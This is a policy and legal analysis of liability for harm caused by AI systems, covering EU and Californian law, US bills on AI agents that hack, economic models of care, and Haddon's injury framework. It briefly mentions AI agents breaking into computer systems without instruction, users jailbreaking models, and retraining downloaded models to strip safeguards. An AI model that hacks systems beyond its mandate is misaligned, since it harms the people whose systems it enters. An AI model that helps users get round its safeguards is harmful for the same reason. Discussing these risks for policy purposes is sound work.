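Incidents involving AI agents have since revived the debate. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the European Parliament, argued for a new law in an interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). But *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties supporting the Commission's president disagree about bringing liability rules back. A Green member responded to the argument about innovation, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

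### What does California's AB 316 change?

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. For example, a company whose AI agent sent customers false debt notices could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

The law does not restrict other defences. A defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly or wholly at fault. OpenAI can therefore still make its main arguments in the Raine case, which concern causation and misuse.

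AB 316 probably changes little in practice. Because an AI system cannot be sued or pay damages, courts were already likely to look for a responsible person or company. The law does not specify how to divide responsibility among the people and companies involved, and it gives an injured person no new right to sue.

### What has Congress proposed?

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which goes much further. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises about the product, and unreasonably dangerous defects. The bill would also restrict their use of contract terms to limit liability.

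Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A pharmacy that only put its name on another company's chatbot might therefore avoid developer liability, whereas the EU directive would treat it as a manufacturer. The bill mainly covers developers and deployers, so a careless user's share of liability would presumably still depend on state comparative fault rules. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

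A Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, focused on AI agents that break into computer systems. Senators from both parties wanted both makers and users to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Senator Hawley planned to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Most other Republicans on the panel worried more about falling behind China.

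Hacking laws usually require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent breaks in without being told to. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act to solve this problem by amending the main federal hacking law. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes the bill's separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards.

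On that account, the bill would make developers easier to hold liable than operators. This is reasonable because a developer can test an agent and limit its abilities before thousands of people use it. But "should have known" is a low standard for a crime, because criminal law usually requires more than ordinary carelessness.

LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, suggested giving victims of AI hacking a right to sue. He also recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when such an attack causes death or serious physical injury, which would avoid the question of intent.

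Reports differ on whether the Hawley-Murphy bill had been introduced by October 1. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, said the senators had "announced" it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had introduced it. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Neither proposal has become law.

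### Could federal law override the states?

Senate negotiators have also discussed a broader bill that would give AI developers a duty of care. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that developers would have to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks", and that the government could block some models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. Congress has not enacted an override, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

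The wording of any override would matter a great deal to someone like Ana. A duty to prevent catastrophes would not help her recover the cost of liver damage, and if the same law displaced California's liability rules, she could end up worse off.

Car law shows how difficult this is to predict. The 1966 vehicle act preserved judge-made liability, but in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim by a driver whose 1987 Honda had no airbag. When the car was made, federal rules deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other forms of passive protection. The court held, by five votes to four, that making Honda liable for its choice would conflict with those rules.

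### Who answers for a self-driving car in Britain?

In the Uber and Tesla crashes, the person in the driving seat was supposed to supervise the machine. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and generally commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, answers to regulators for how the car drives and can be fined or lose its authorisation.

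The user-in-charge still has duties, such as making sure the car is insured and children wear seat belts, and must be fit to take over. If the car asks them to drive and they do not respond within the time allowed, they lose their protection. That time should be long enough for someone who has not been watching the road to respond, which avoids the worst kind of moral crumple zone.

The act would not have protected the Tesla drivers in Florida, because Autopilot required them to keep watching. But it criminalises marketing driver assistance in a way that could lead people to think the car drives itself. The government planned to launch the whole system in the second half of 2027.

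Under a British act of 2018, the car's insurer pays people injured in a crash that a self-driving car causes, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Victims do not have to prove a defect in the software. British law has no equivalent for chatbots, but the Law Commission's *Product liability* page invites comments on reform until January 14, 2027.

### How would Ana's case turn out in Europe and California?

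Suppose Ana's chatbot came out after December 8, 2026, and her losses total 100,000 in the local currency, with 60,000 for medical bills and lost wages and 40,000 for pain and suffering. Suppose also that a court finds her 20 percent at fault for not reading the packet.

In an EU country that has adopted the directive, Ana could sue the pharmacy, the AI company or both. She would show the court the chatbot's reply and ask for the companies' test results. If the court found a defect and reduced her award in proportion to her fault, she would receive 80,000. But the directive allows courts to reduce the award without requiring them to, so the amount would depend on national law.

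In California she would also receive 80,000 under strict liability, but she would first have to persuade the judge that the chatbot was a product. If the judge called it a service, she would need to prove that one of the companies had been careless. AB 316 would stop the companies from blaming the model's autonomy, but they could still blame her.

The result changes if Ana passes the advice on to her father and he is injured. Assume he did nothing wrong and the court again finds Ana 20 percent at fault. In the EU, the companies would owe him all his damages, because another person's carelessness doesn't reduce their liability. In California, they would owe him the full 60,000 for bills and wages. But state law makes each defendant pay only its own share of damages for pain and suffering, so the companies would not have to cover Ana's 20 percent of the other 40,000.

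| Who is injured | EU directive | California strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, 20% at fault | 80,000, if the court reduces the award by her share | 80,000 |
| Her father, with Ana 20% at fault | 100,000 | 92,000 |

Losing could still cost the companies more in California. If the AI company knew from its tests that the model often got doses wrong and hid this from the pharmacy, a jury might add punitive damages, which the directive does not provide for.

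## How should responsibility be split between developers, deployers and users?

The EU and California would divide the cost of Ana's father's injury differently, but comparing their laws does not show which division is better. Legal scholars and economists judge such rules by what each would lead people to do before anyone gets hurt, and what that would cost.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

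Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, proposed that courts make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay for an accident instead of looking for the party at fault. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, explain that his goal was to minimise the total cost of accidents, including injuries, precautions, the hardship of a loss that falls on one person, and the expense of running the courts. The court asks who was "in the best position to make the cost-benefit analysis" and act on it. It does not have to decide whether the accident was worth preventing, because the party that pays will have good reason to work that out.

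A court in Venice used similar reasoning in 2003, after a schoolgirl was severely injured when she fell against a glass wall in a gym class. The school could have fitted unbreakable glass, and began to do so after the accident. The girl could have protected herself only by missing the class. The judge found the authorities negligent and added that the loss should fall on whoever could best control the risk.

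Suppose one in 1,000 users of an AI product suffers a $10,000 injury each year, an average of $10 of harm per user. The developer can add a safeguard that costs $2 per user and prevents 60 percent of the harm. Users can also be cautious, which takes $5 worth of time and effort each and prevents 30 percent of whatever harm remains.

| Precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost if caution costs $5 | Total cost if caution costs $0.50 |
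|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Safeguard only | $4.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Caution only | $7.00 | $12.00 | $7.50 |
| Both | $2.80 | $9.80 | $5.30 |

If caution by users costs $5, the cheapest option is the safeguard alone. Caution would prevent only $1.20 of harm with the safeguard and $3 without it, so it would not be worthwhile in either case. The developer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider. If the law left the whole loss with users, they would still not take care, and the developer would have less reason to add the safeguard.

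### What if both sides should take care?

The economist Steven Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that looking for a single cheapest avoider makes sense only if either side could prevent the accident alone. In his more general model, the injurer spends *x* on care and the victim spends *y*. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*, *y*), falls as either spends more. If an accident does harm *h*, the best combination of *x* and *y* minimises *x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*)*h*, the cost of both sides' care plus the expected harm.

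Now suppose that caution costs only 50 cents, perhaps because it means glancing at a packet instead of phoning a doctor. The total cost is lowest, at $5.30, when the developer adds the safeguard and users are cautious. But if the developer must compensate every injured user in full, users gain nothing by spending the 50 cents. Real users would still have a reason to be careful, because money cannot fully make up for liver damage, but the model includes only monetary costs.

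Shavell's solution lets the developer refuse compensation to careless users. A careless user would then bear $4 of expected harm, so users will spend 50 cents on care to avoid bearing that harm. The developer still has to compensate careful users, so it adds the $2 safeguard to prevent $4.20 of the $7 in harm it would otherwise pay for. A negligence rule, which makes the developer pay only if it leaves out the safeguard, leads to the same precautions.

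| Rule | Does the developer add the safeguard? | Are users cautious? | Total cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users bear all the harm | No | Yes | $7.50 |
| The developer pays for all the harm | Yes | No | $6.00 |
| The developer pays, except to careless users | Yes | Yes | $5.30 |
| The developer pays only if it left out the safeguard | Yes | Yes | $5.30 |

The first row assumes that users cannot tell whether a product has the safeguard. If they could, some would pay more for a product with it, and the developer might add the safeguard without the threat of liability.

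Refusing all compensation to careless users is harsher than necessary. Under comparative fault, a careless user loses only part of the award. In this example, any reduction above 12.5 percent is enough, because 12.5 percent of $4 is 50 cents. The 20 percent reduction in Ana's case would therefore give a well-informed user enough reason to read the packet. A much larger reduction would mainly move money from the injured person to the company.

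Juries may already be reluctant to leave careless victims with nothing. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites research by Best and Donohue on states that bar compensation once a victim's share of fault reaches 51 percent. Juries in those states were less likely than juries in states without a bar to assign a victim more than 50 percent of the fault.

The last two rules in the table produce the same precautions, but different people bear the remaining $2.80 of harm. Under the negligence rule, users bear it and the product's price does not include it, so people who underestimate the danger will use the product too much. A negligence rule also works only for precautions that a court can assess. If judges never learn about a useful test that the developer could have run on its model, the developer will not be held liable for skipping it. Under strict liability, the developer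 has a reason to look for such tests itself.

### What does the example leave out?

The example assumes that users know the risk. Suppose a user thinks the product is ten times safer than it is. With the safeguard in place, her expected harm is $4, but she believes it is 40 cents, so she won't spend 50 cents to avoid it. Refusing her compensation would punish her without making her more careful. Ana may have been in this position, since she trusted a pharmacy's website. People who understand a risk also have lapses, and Shavell gives the example of a driver who swerves while sneezing.

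*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users know best how they will use a system but may not know about weaknesses found earlier in the supply chain. A developer that hides its test results makes it harder for deployers and users to take sensible precautions.

When the harm falls on a third party, a user who cannot be sued gains nothing by being careful, and the victim may be unable to take any precautions. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes how Google's AI summary falsely identified Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, as a sex offender. MacIsaac could not have prevented this by using Google more carefully. Customers also have less reason to pay extra to protect strangers than to protect themselves, so liability matters more when strangers are at risk.

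Liability gives a company little reason to prevent harm it could never pay for. Suppose a developer worth $500 million releases a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. A safeguard that halves the chance would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year. But the company's owners can lose only $500 million, so the safeguard saves them $250,000 a year. They would not buy it for $1 million a year unless a regulator or an insurer required it.

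Very small harms cause the opposite difficulty, because nobody sues over them. Shavell imagines a $100 injury that is certain to happen if the injurer takes no precaution, but has only a 1 in 100 chance of happening if the injurer spends $1 on one. If a lawsuit costs $200, the victim won't sue, so the injurer won't spend the dollar. Many chatbot errors may be like this. A regulator or an attorney general who acts for thousands of users can give the company a reason to fix an error that no individual would sue over.

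Liability can also discourage useful products. In Shavell's model, a company raises its price to cover the harm that remains, and people who value the product at more than its full cost keep buying it. This works less well when the product is free. Suppose a free chatbot is worth $30 to each user and earns its developer $3 per user from advertising. If the developer had to spend $2 per user on the safeguard and $4 on damages, it would lose $3 per user. It might close the service or charge a fee that drives away people who benefit from it much more than they are harmed.

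### Where does the deployer fit in?

A deployer may also be able to reduce harm cheaply. Suppose the pharmacy could check the chatbot's doses against the packet for 20 cents per user, and this would prevent $2 of the $4 of harm that remains after the developer's safeguard. The check is worth having, but the pharmacy has little reason to run it if only the developer is liable.

The two companies could solve this with a contract in which the developer charges less to pharmacies that run the check, which would save both companies money. The economist Ronald Coase argued that when people can bargain easily, they will settle on the cheapest precautions whoever is liable. So the division of responsibility between developer and deployer matters less than the one between the companies and everyone else. Ana cannot bargain with the developer over its safety testing, and her father had no dealings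 with either company.

Even a developer that nobody can sue can have some reason to improve its model if it bargains with the businesses that use it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a developer that supplies a model to several competing businesses, which bear all the costs of unsafe behaviour. The developer negotiates its fee with each business, and both sides may invest in safety to increase their profits. But the businesses will pay only for safety that saves them money. If nobody can sue them and unsafe behaviour doesn't hurt their reputations, they have no reason to pay for safety.

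*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's reasoning to this whole chain of companies. If several parties can each reduce the risk, any party that faces no liability will probably invest too little in doing so. The paper points out that a human supervisor who approves an AI system's final step may be liable while the designer of a faulty memory component is not. In economic terms, this moral crumple zone gives the incentive to reduce the risk to someone who may be unable to correct the fault.

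Rules about proof can also leave everyone without an incentive to prevent harm. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. If three companies are equally likely to have caused an error, each has about a 33 percent chance of being the cause, so none of them pays. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests borrowing from the American law on cleaning up toxic waste sites, so that each contributor would owe a share unless it could prove otherwise. The companies would then have a reason to keep records showing who did what.

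### Should makers pay for deliberate misuse?

Deliberate misuse is the hardest case for this approach, because the user wants to cause the harm and will try to defeat any safeguard. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that makers should usually pay anyway. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (Wentworth, 2023) begins with a story about an aeroplane that had identical levers, side by side, for its flaps and its landing gear. Pilots kept retracting the wheels by mistake as they landed. The problem was solved by attaching a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever so that pilots could feel the difference.

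Wentworth argues that if enough people use a product, some will certainly make mistakes and misuse it on purpose. Telling users to behave will not stop all of them, so in his view the only way to prevent the harm is to design products that prevent it. He would hold carmakers liable for typical crashes and let them add the cost to the price of the car. They would then have a strong reason to invent safety features such as a sensor that detects alcohol on a driver's breath. AI companies would pay for harm from deepfakes and false statements, and could respond by raising prices or shutting out the worst users.

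He stresses that liability does not ban an activity. A railway that is liable for crops burned by its sparks can keep running trains if they are worth more than the crops. For the same reason, he opposes punitive damages, which can make a company abandon a product that does more good than harm. By that reasoning, the jury in *Benavides* should not have awarded punitive damages against Tesla.

Makers can foresee misuse because it is certain to happen, but they may not be able to prevent it cheaply. Wentworth also underestimates what pressure on users can achieve. Sobriety checkpoints and seat belt laws both changed how drivers behaved.

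Commenters on Wentworth's essay also objected that careless and malicious users call for different treatment. A better lever saves every pilot from having to pay constant attention. A user can refrain from fraud without any effort, but the designer has to outwit someone who can keep trying new methods. In the earlier example, a safeguard that stops 60 percent of careless harm might stop only 10 percent of deliberate harm. The developer would then spend $2 to prevent $1 of damage.

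Another commenter compared AI models to chainsaws. A chainsaw cannot detect whether someone is using it to cut wood or attack a person, and its maker cannot supervise the buyer. If the maker had to pay for every murder committed with its chainsaws, it might have to stop selling them. The maker can reasonably be held responsible for a guard that breaks or a missing off switch, because it controls how the saw is made.

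Wentworth responded to the objection about malice by suggesting that victims collect damages from the maker, which could then sue the culprit. This would help when a culprit has injured many people and cannot pay them all, but it might not prevent any attacks. One critic argued that if Boeing had to pay for terrorism, fares would rise and airlines would fly less, but the number of terrorists would stay the same. Travellers would lose useful flights without anyone becoming safer.

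Some critics also feared that juries would punish rich companies regardless of the evidence. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites work by Hans that found no support for the simple version of that theory.

### Can a model recognise misuse?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model often lacks the information it needs to refuse a harmful request. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a dangerous link. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, while the harmful part is the linked web page, which the model never sees. A model could avoid writing such emails only by refusing to write most emails.

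The same problem arises with disinformation. Someone can ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and then publish the summary under a misleading headline. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which misleading but factually true posts had about 50 times the impact of false ones. A model that never wrote anything false would do little to prevent such posts.

They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, with some exceptions. Email filters can check links in messages, for example, and a company that hosts a model can look at hundreds of requests from one account together instead of judging each one alone. One exception is sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce because they are harmful in any context. Developers may also decide to block all nude images because a model can't tell whether the person shown has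 consented, even though this stops some legitimate uses.

The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* accepts that many safeguards belong outside the model but objects to ruling out safeguards within it. The best place for a safeguard depends on the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies less to AI agents than to the chatbots of 2024. An agent that writes the email, builds a fake bank website and collects the passwords has information about every step of the fraud. A criminal could still hide the purpose by giving each task to a different system, but that takes more effort.

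The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a similar point in Oman Observer's *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024). In 2017 a man drove into a crowd protesting against a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. Acemoglu writes that no amount of safety research would have prevented someone from using a car as a weapon there. He may be too pessimistic about carmakers, since automatic brakes that detect pedestrians might stop some attacks. But a driver can often override the brakes, and a city can protect a crowd more reliably with barriers.

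Acemoglu worries mainly that the companies and governments controlling powerful AI will misuse it themselves, in which case safeguards against misuse by customers would not help. He wants stronger institutions to restrain those companies and governments, and he does not conclude that only users are responsible.

### Does a user's crime end the maker's responsibility?

Someone whose actions made a harm possible is sometimes not liable if another person then deliberately caused it. Lawyers call the later act an intervening act, or *novus actus interveniens*. If a shop sells a kitchen knife to an ordinary customer who later stabs someone, the customer's crime normally relieves the shop of liability. But a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can be liable if the stranger assaults the guest, because the risk of such a crime is the reason for guarding keys.

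*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers how a developer might use this defence after a user "jailbreaks" a model (gets round its safeguards). The developer would have to identify the user and prove the jailbreak took place, and might also have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The paper argues that the defence should succeed only if the jailbreak was sophisticated, because otherwise a developer with weak safeguards could escape liability by pointing out how easily a user had defeated them.

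That distinction is sensible, but courts would have to keep up with the technology. A trick that takes an expert a month to discover can be on a public forum the next day for anyone to copy. The developer should have a reasonable time to block it, after which the trick should no longer be an excuse. The requirement to identify the user is harder to justify, because a criminal who uses a false name may have used an equally sophisticated method, and the user's anonymity is not evidence of whether the developer was careful.

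### Where does the comparison with cars break down?

People mainly use cars to travel on roads, so engineers can test them in realistic conditions. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that engineers assess a self-driving car for a particular set of road layouts, speed limits and weather. Developers of general-purpose models usually test for broader dangers, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb, without knowing where businesses will use it. This makes a risk-utility test hard to apply, because the model's benefits and dangers depend on how it is used.

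The car comparison therefore works better for a deployer such as the pharmacy, which knows who its customers are and what they will ask. One of Wentworth's critics compared a bare model to steel, whose makers do not insure every product that contains it. That comparison is imperfect because developers train the model how to talk to customers. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that long conversations can weaken a chatbot's safety training, a flaw that could affect every business using the model. The institute recommends that deployers assess the risks of specific uses, which they are better placed to understand.

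Chatbots also differ from cars because making a chatbot refuse a question might stop someone from learning or saying something, while moving a fuel tank does not. The danger to free speech is greatest when the information is true and mostly harmless, and much smaller when a company's chatbot gives a customer false advice. According to Schneier, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026 and rejected the argument that "users can check for themselves". In an earlier Canadian case, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the airline had to honour a discount the chatbot had promised.

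Schneier compares Google to a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints, but Google publishes on a much larger scale. He estimates that it produces 16,000 wrong AI summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10 percent. That figure is probably too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but even a tenth of it would be 1,600 a second. Most of the errors do no harm. Making Google pay for the harmful ones could lead it to improve the summaries or to stop offering them on sensitive subjects.

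Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. These developers cannot monitor, correct or recall the copies. A carmaker also loses control of a car when it sells it, but it can contact the owner and repair a fault, and the owner cannot make copies of the car. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues that removing safeguards should reduce the developer's share of liability and increase that of the deployer or user.

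That is fair when removing the safeguards takes skill and effort. If anyone can remove them in an afternoon, the developer could have foreseen their removal when it decided to publish the model. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest asking how much danger a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. By that standard, they judged in 2024 that open image generators substantially increased the risk of sexual images made without consent. In criminal law, *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) finds that a provider's liability for users' abusive images of children can depend on how the provider published the model, whether someone modified it and where it runs.

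Liability for downloadable models could also fall heavily on volunteers. A commenter asked Wentworth whether his proposal would ban free software, and he replied that developers could protect themselves by forming a limited-liability company. Another commenter pointed out that a large corporation could do the same with a subsidiary that owned nothing. Courts sometimes disregard such arrangements, but a victim would have to pay to litigate that issue too.

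A developer that hosts its own model has much more control than any carmaker of the 1960s. General Motors could not watch Erling Larsen drive, whereas a hosting company can examine users' requests, suspend an account and change the model for everyone overnight. This control supports a continuing duty to look for serious misuse and act on clear warnings, but it does not justify reading every private conversation in case someone is dangerous, because that would invade the privacy of millions of innocent people. Even when the company sees a request, it may not see what the user does with the answer.

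### What do recent proposals recommend?

The Trump administration wants to rely heavily on lawsuits to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". But the law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Relying on existing liability law could therefore leave no one responsible for some harms.

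Most scholarly proposals give responsibility to whoever has control, though they define control differently. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) recommends looking at each party's ability to prevent the harm and to pay for it afterwards. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would divide an AI system into layers and hold each company responsible for the layers it controls. Under that approach, the pharmacy would not be responsible for a model it could not change, even if a contract named it as the chatbot's owner. This would protect the pharmacy from becoming a liability sink, but Ana might have to work out which layer was at fault.

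*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* discusses a health chatbot that gives dangerous advice in reply to a neutral question, much as Ana's did. The harm comes from the model's tendency to invent facts, a decision about when it should refuse to answer, and its use in a risky setting, so nobody can trace it to one choice. The paper therefore proposes requiring the company to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk.

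*Acting with AI* (2026) divides responsibility according to who planned the harmful action. A developer would bear more responsibility if its agent had worked out the plan much as an independent contractor would. If the AI was only a defective tool, ordinary strict liability would apply, as it probably would to Ana's chatbot. The test requires good records of what the user and the system did, and *Acting with AI* accepts that strict liability serves victims better without them.

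The proposals disagree most about whether a careful developer should ever have to pay for harm. *Operational Agency* (2026) would excuse the developer if no reasonable developer could have predicted the behaviour that caused the harm and poor safeguards had not made that behaviour possible. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model state law that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The draft treats developing and releasing these models as abnormally dangerous, a category that has traditionally included blasting with explosives. According to Stanciuc, a draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would also hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

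In Shavell's model, strict liability is the better rule when strangers suffer the harm and cannot protect themselves. It encourages developers to look for precautions a court would not think of, and to consider whether a dangerous product is worth releasing. But a company cannot pay more than it has. In a summary of its model law, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute says that one failure could cause losses too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to bear. Many developers could not bear them either, so rules that prevent such a disaster matter more than the right to sue afterwards.

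Under the AI LEAD Act, the Senate's product liability bill, deployers could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and able to pay, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This makes sense for a small shop that had no way to improve the model it bought, but the weakness is that it could also excuse a pharmacy that could have checked every dose for 20 cents.

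These proposals cover users in less detail. On the economic argument, users' responsibility should depend on how easily they can take precautions. A lawyer is trained to look up cases and can check one that a chatbot has cited. Ana had a fever, no training and a reassuring answer from a pharmacy, so a court should expect less of her. A user who deliberately harms someone should be the first to pay, however good or bad the safeguards were.

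A company's share of responsibility for deliberate misuse could then depend on when it could realistically have stopped it. Suppose a fraudster uses one account on a hosted model to write 10,000 emails made to look like they come from a bank. The first few might look like ordinary marketing. If reasonable monitoring would have caught the pattern after 500, the developer could share liability for losses from the other 9,500, much as a carmaker is liable for an enhanced injury. If the fraudster had downloaded the model instead, the developer could not have intervened, and a court could judge only its decision to publish the weights and the precautions it took beforehand.

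## Can an AI incident be analysed by what happens before, during and after it?

William Haddon, the physician who ran America's first federal car safety agencies, sorted ways of reducing injuries by whether they act before, during or after a crash. His method applies fairly well to AI incidents, although one of its central ideas, energy, does not. For example, a company might stop a fraudster before the first of 10,000 emails, partway through, or only after some recipients have lost money.

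### Injury as energy

Haddon argued that injuries have specific agents, just as infections do. A burn, cut or electric shock requires energy, just as malaria requires a parasite. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), he credited the psychologist James Gibson with identifying these agents in 1961, and said he himself had reached the same conclusion independently three months later.

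Runyan and Baker (2009) write in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* that energy does damage when it reaches the body in amounts or at rates that the body cannot withstand. Astronauts absorb huge amounts of energy during a launch, but slowly enough to avoid harm. A few injuries need a slightly different explanation, such as drowning, which interferes with the body's normal use of energy, and frostbite, which comes from a lack of heat.

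Haddon called the person at risk the host. An object that carries energy to the host, such as a live wire or a moving car, is a vehicle in the medical sense, just as contaminated water is a vehicle for typhoid.

Haddon's late-1960s paper *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem* divided the problem into what happens before, during and after a crash. Drink, worn tyres and bad signs make a crash more likely. During the crash, door latches and steering columns help determine whether anyone gets hurt, and how badly. Afterwards, survival can depend on the ambulance. Haddon believed that poor emergency services caused tens of thousands of needless deaths in America each year. In a survey of 133 cities and towns, 76 percent of those that replied reported no specific training in getting injured people out of wrecked vehicles.

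The Haddon matrix sets these phases against the factors that contribute to an injury: the person, the product and the surroundings. The table below applies it to the 1970 death of Kirk Daly, who was thrown out through the driver's door after his Opel hit a freeway fence. Some entries are general measures from sample matrices by SafetyLit and in Iowa DOT's *Sample Haddon Matrix Applied to Motor Vehicle Crashes*, and a few were not available in 1970.

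| Phase | Person | Car | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Driving sober | Good brakes and tyres, stability control | Speed limits, drink-driving checks |
| Event | Wearing the harness, locking the door | A latch that stays shut, no exposed door button | A barrier that does not snag the car |
| Post-event | General health | A fuel tank that does not leak, an automatic call for help | Trained ambulance crews, a nearby trauma hospital |

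Daly's family sued over how the car performed during the crash, which is one cell of the matrix, while GM pointed to Daly's own conduct. Both could be right, because the matrix lists opportunities to reduce an injury and doesn't rank its causes.

In *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, Baker and Haddon (1974) warned against choosing a remedy by the importance of the cause it addresses. They thought alcohol was probably the most important human factor in starting serious crashes. But an airbag or a good guardrail could save a drunk driver, a suicidal driver or a sober one with a burst tyre. Appeals to drivers could fail even when they were well made. Researchers showed a professional seat belt campaign on only one of a town's two television cables, and belt use did not rise. Showing it nationally would have cost about seven million dollars.

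### Haddon's ten strategies

Haddon came to prefer a list of ten strategies to the matrix. He first published the list in 1970, and by 1980 he had extended it from energy to hazards of every kind, including oil spills, weapons and governments that wage war. The examples in the second column are Haddon's, while the AI measures in the third were devised for this report.

| Strategy | Haddon's example | Possible AI measure |
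|---|---|---|
| Do not create the hazard | Not producing plutonium | Leave out a feature that undresses people |
| Create less of it | Less lead in paint | Give an agent only the permissions it needs |
| Prevent its release | Pasteurising milk | Refuse harmful requests |
| Slow or redirect its release | Brakes | Limit how many images an account can make per hour |
| Separate it from people in time or space | Evacuation | Test a hacking agent away from the internet |
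| Put a barrier in between | Surgeons' gloves | Check each reply before the user sees it |
| Change its basic qualities | Roadside poles that break away | Make deletions recoverable |
| Make the target more resistant | Immunisation | Repair software flaws that an agent could exploit |
| Begin to counter the damage | Rescuing the shipwrecked | Remove images, shut out intruders |
| Repair and rehabilitate | Physical rehabilitation | Restore data, compensate and counsel victims |

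Haddon stressed that neither the list nor the matrix was "a formula or guide for action in specific cases". They help people think of options, but don't show which option works best or whether it is worth its cost. Runyan and Baker particularly value the first strategy because it makes people ask whether a dangerous product has to exist.

The strategies also don't require a full understanding of the cause. Pasteurisation makes milk safe even if nobody knows which germs were in it. That is encouraging for AI, because developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular sentence.

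### What are the event, the energy and the host in an AI incident?

The definitions here are this reference's own, because Haddon did not apply his scheme to AI. The event begins when an AI system produces a harmful output or takes a harmful action, and lasts while that output or action is still reaching people or things it can damage. The pre-event phase covers whatever made the harm more or less likely, including the model's training and the user's request. The post-event phase covers the response to the incident.

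The harmful output or action takes the place of energy, because the harm could not have happened without it. The AI system and the product built around it are the vehicle. The host is the person or organisation harmed. The surroundings are everything outside the product, such as laws, police, hospitals and other websites.

Users need their own column in the matrix, because someone who misuses an AI system is often harming somebody else, whereas a driver in a crash is usually at risk too. Adding a column is consistent with Haddon's approach, since he described "a family of matrices varied to suit their uses".

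In Ana's case, the event begins with the chatbot's wrong answer about the painkiller. Testing the model on dosage questions would be a pre-event measure. An automatic check of the answer against the packet would work during the event, like an airbag, because the model would already have made its mistake. Ana's treatment in hospital is part of the post-event phase.

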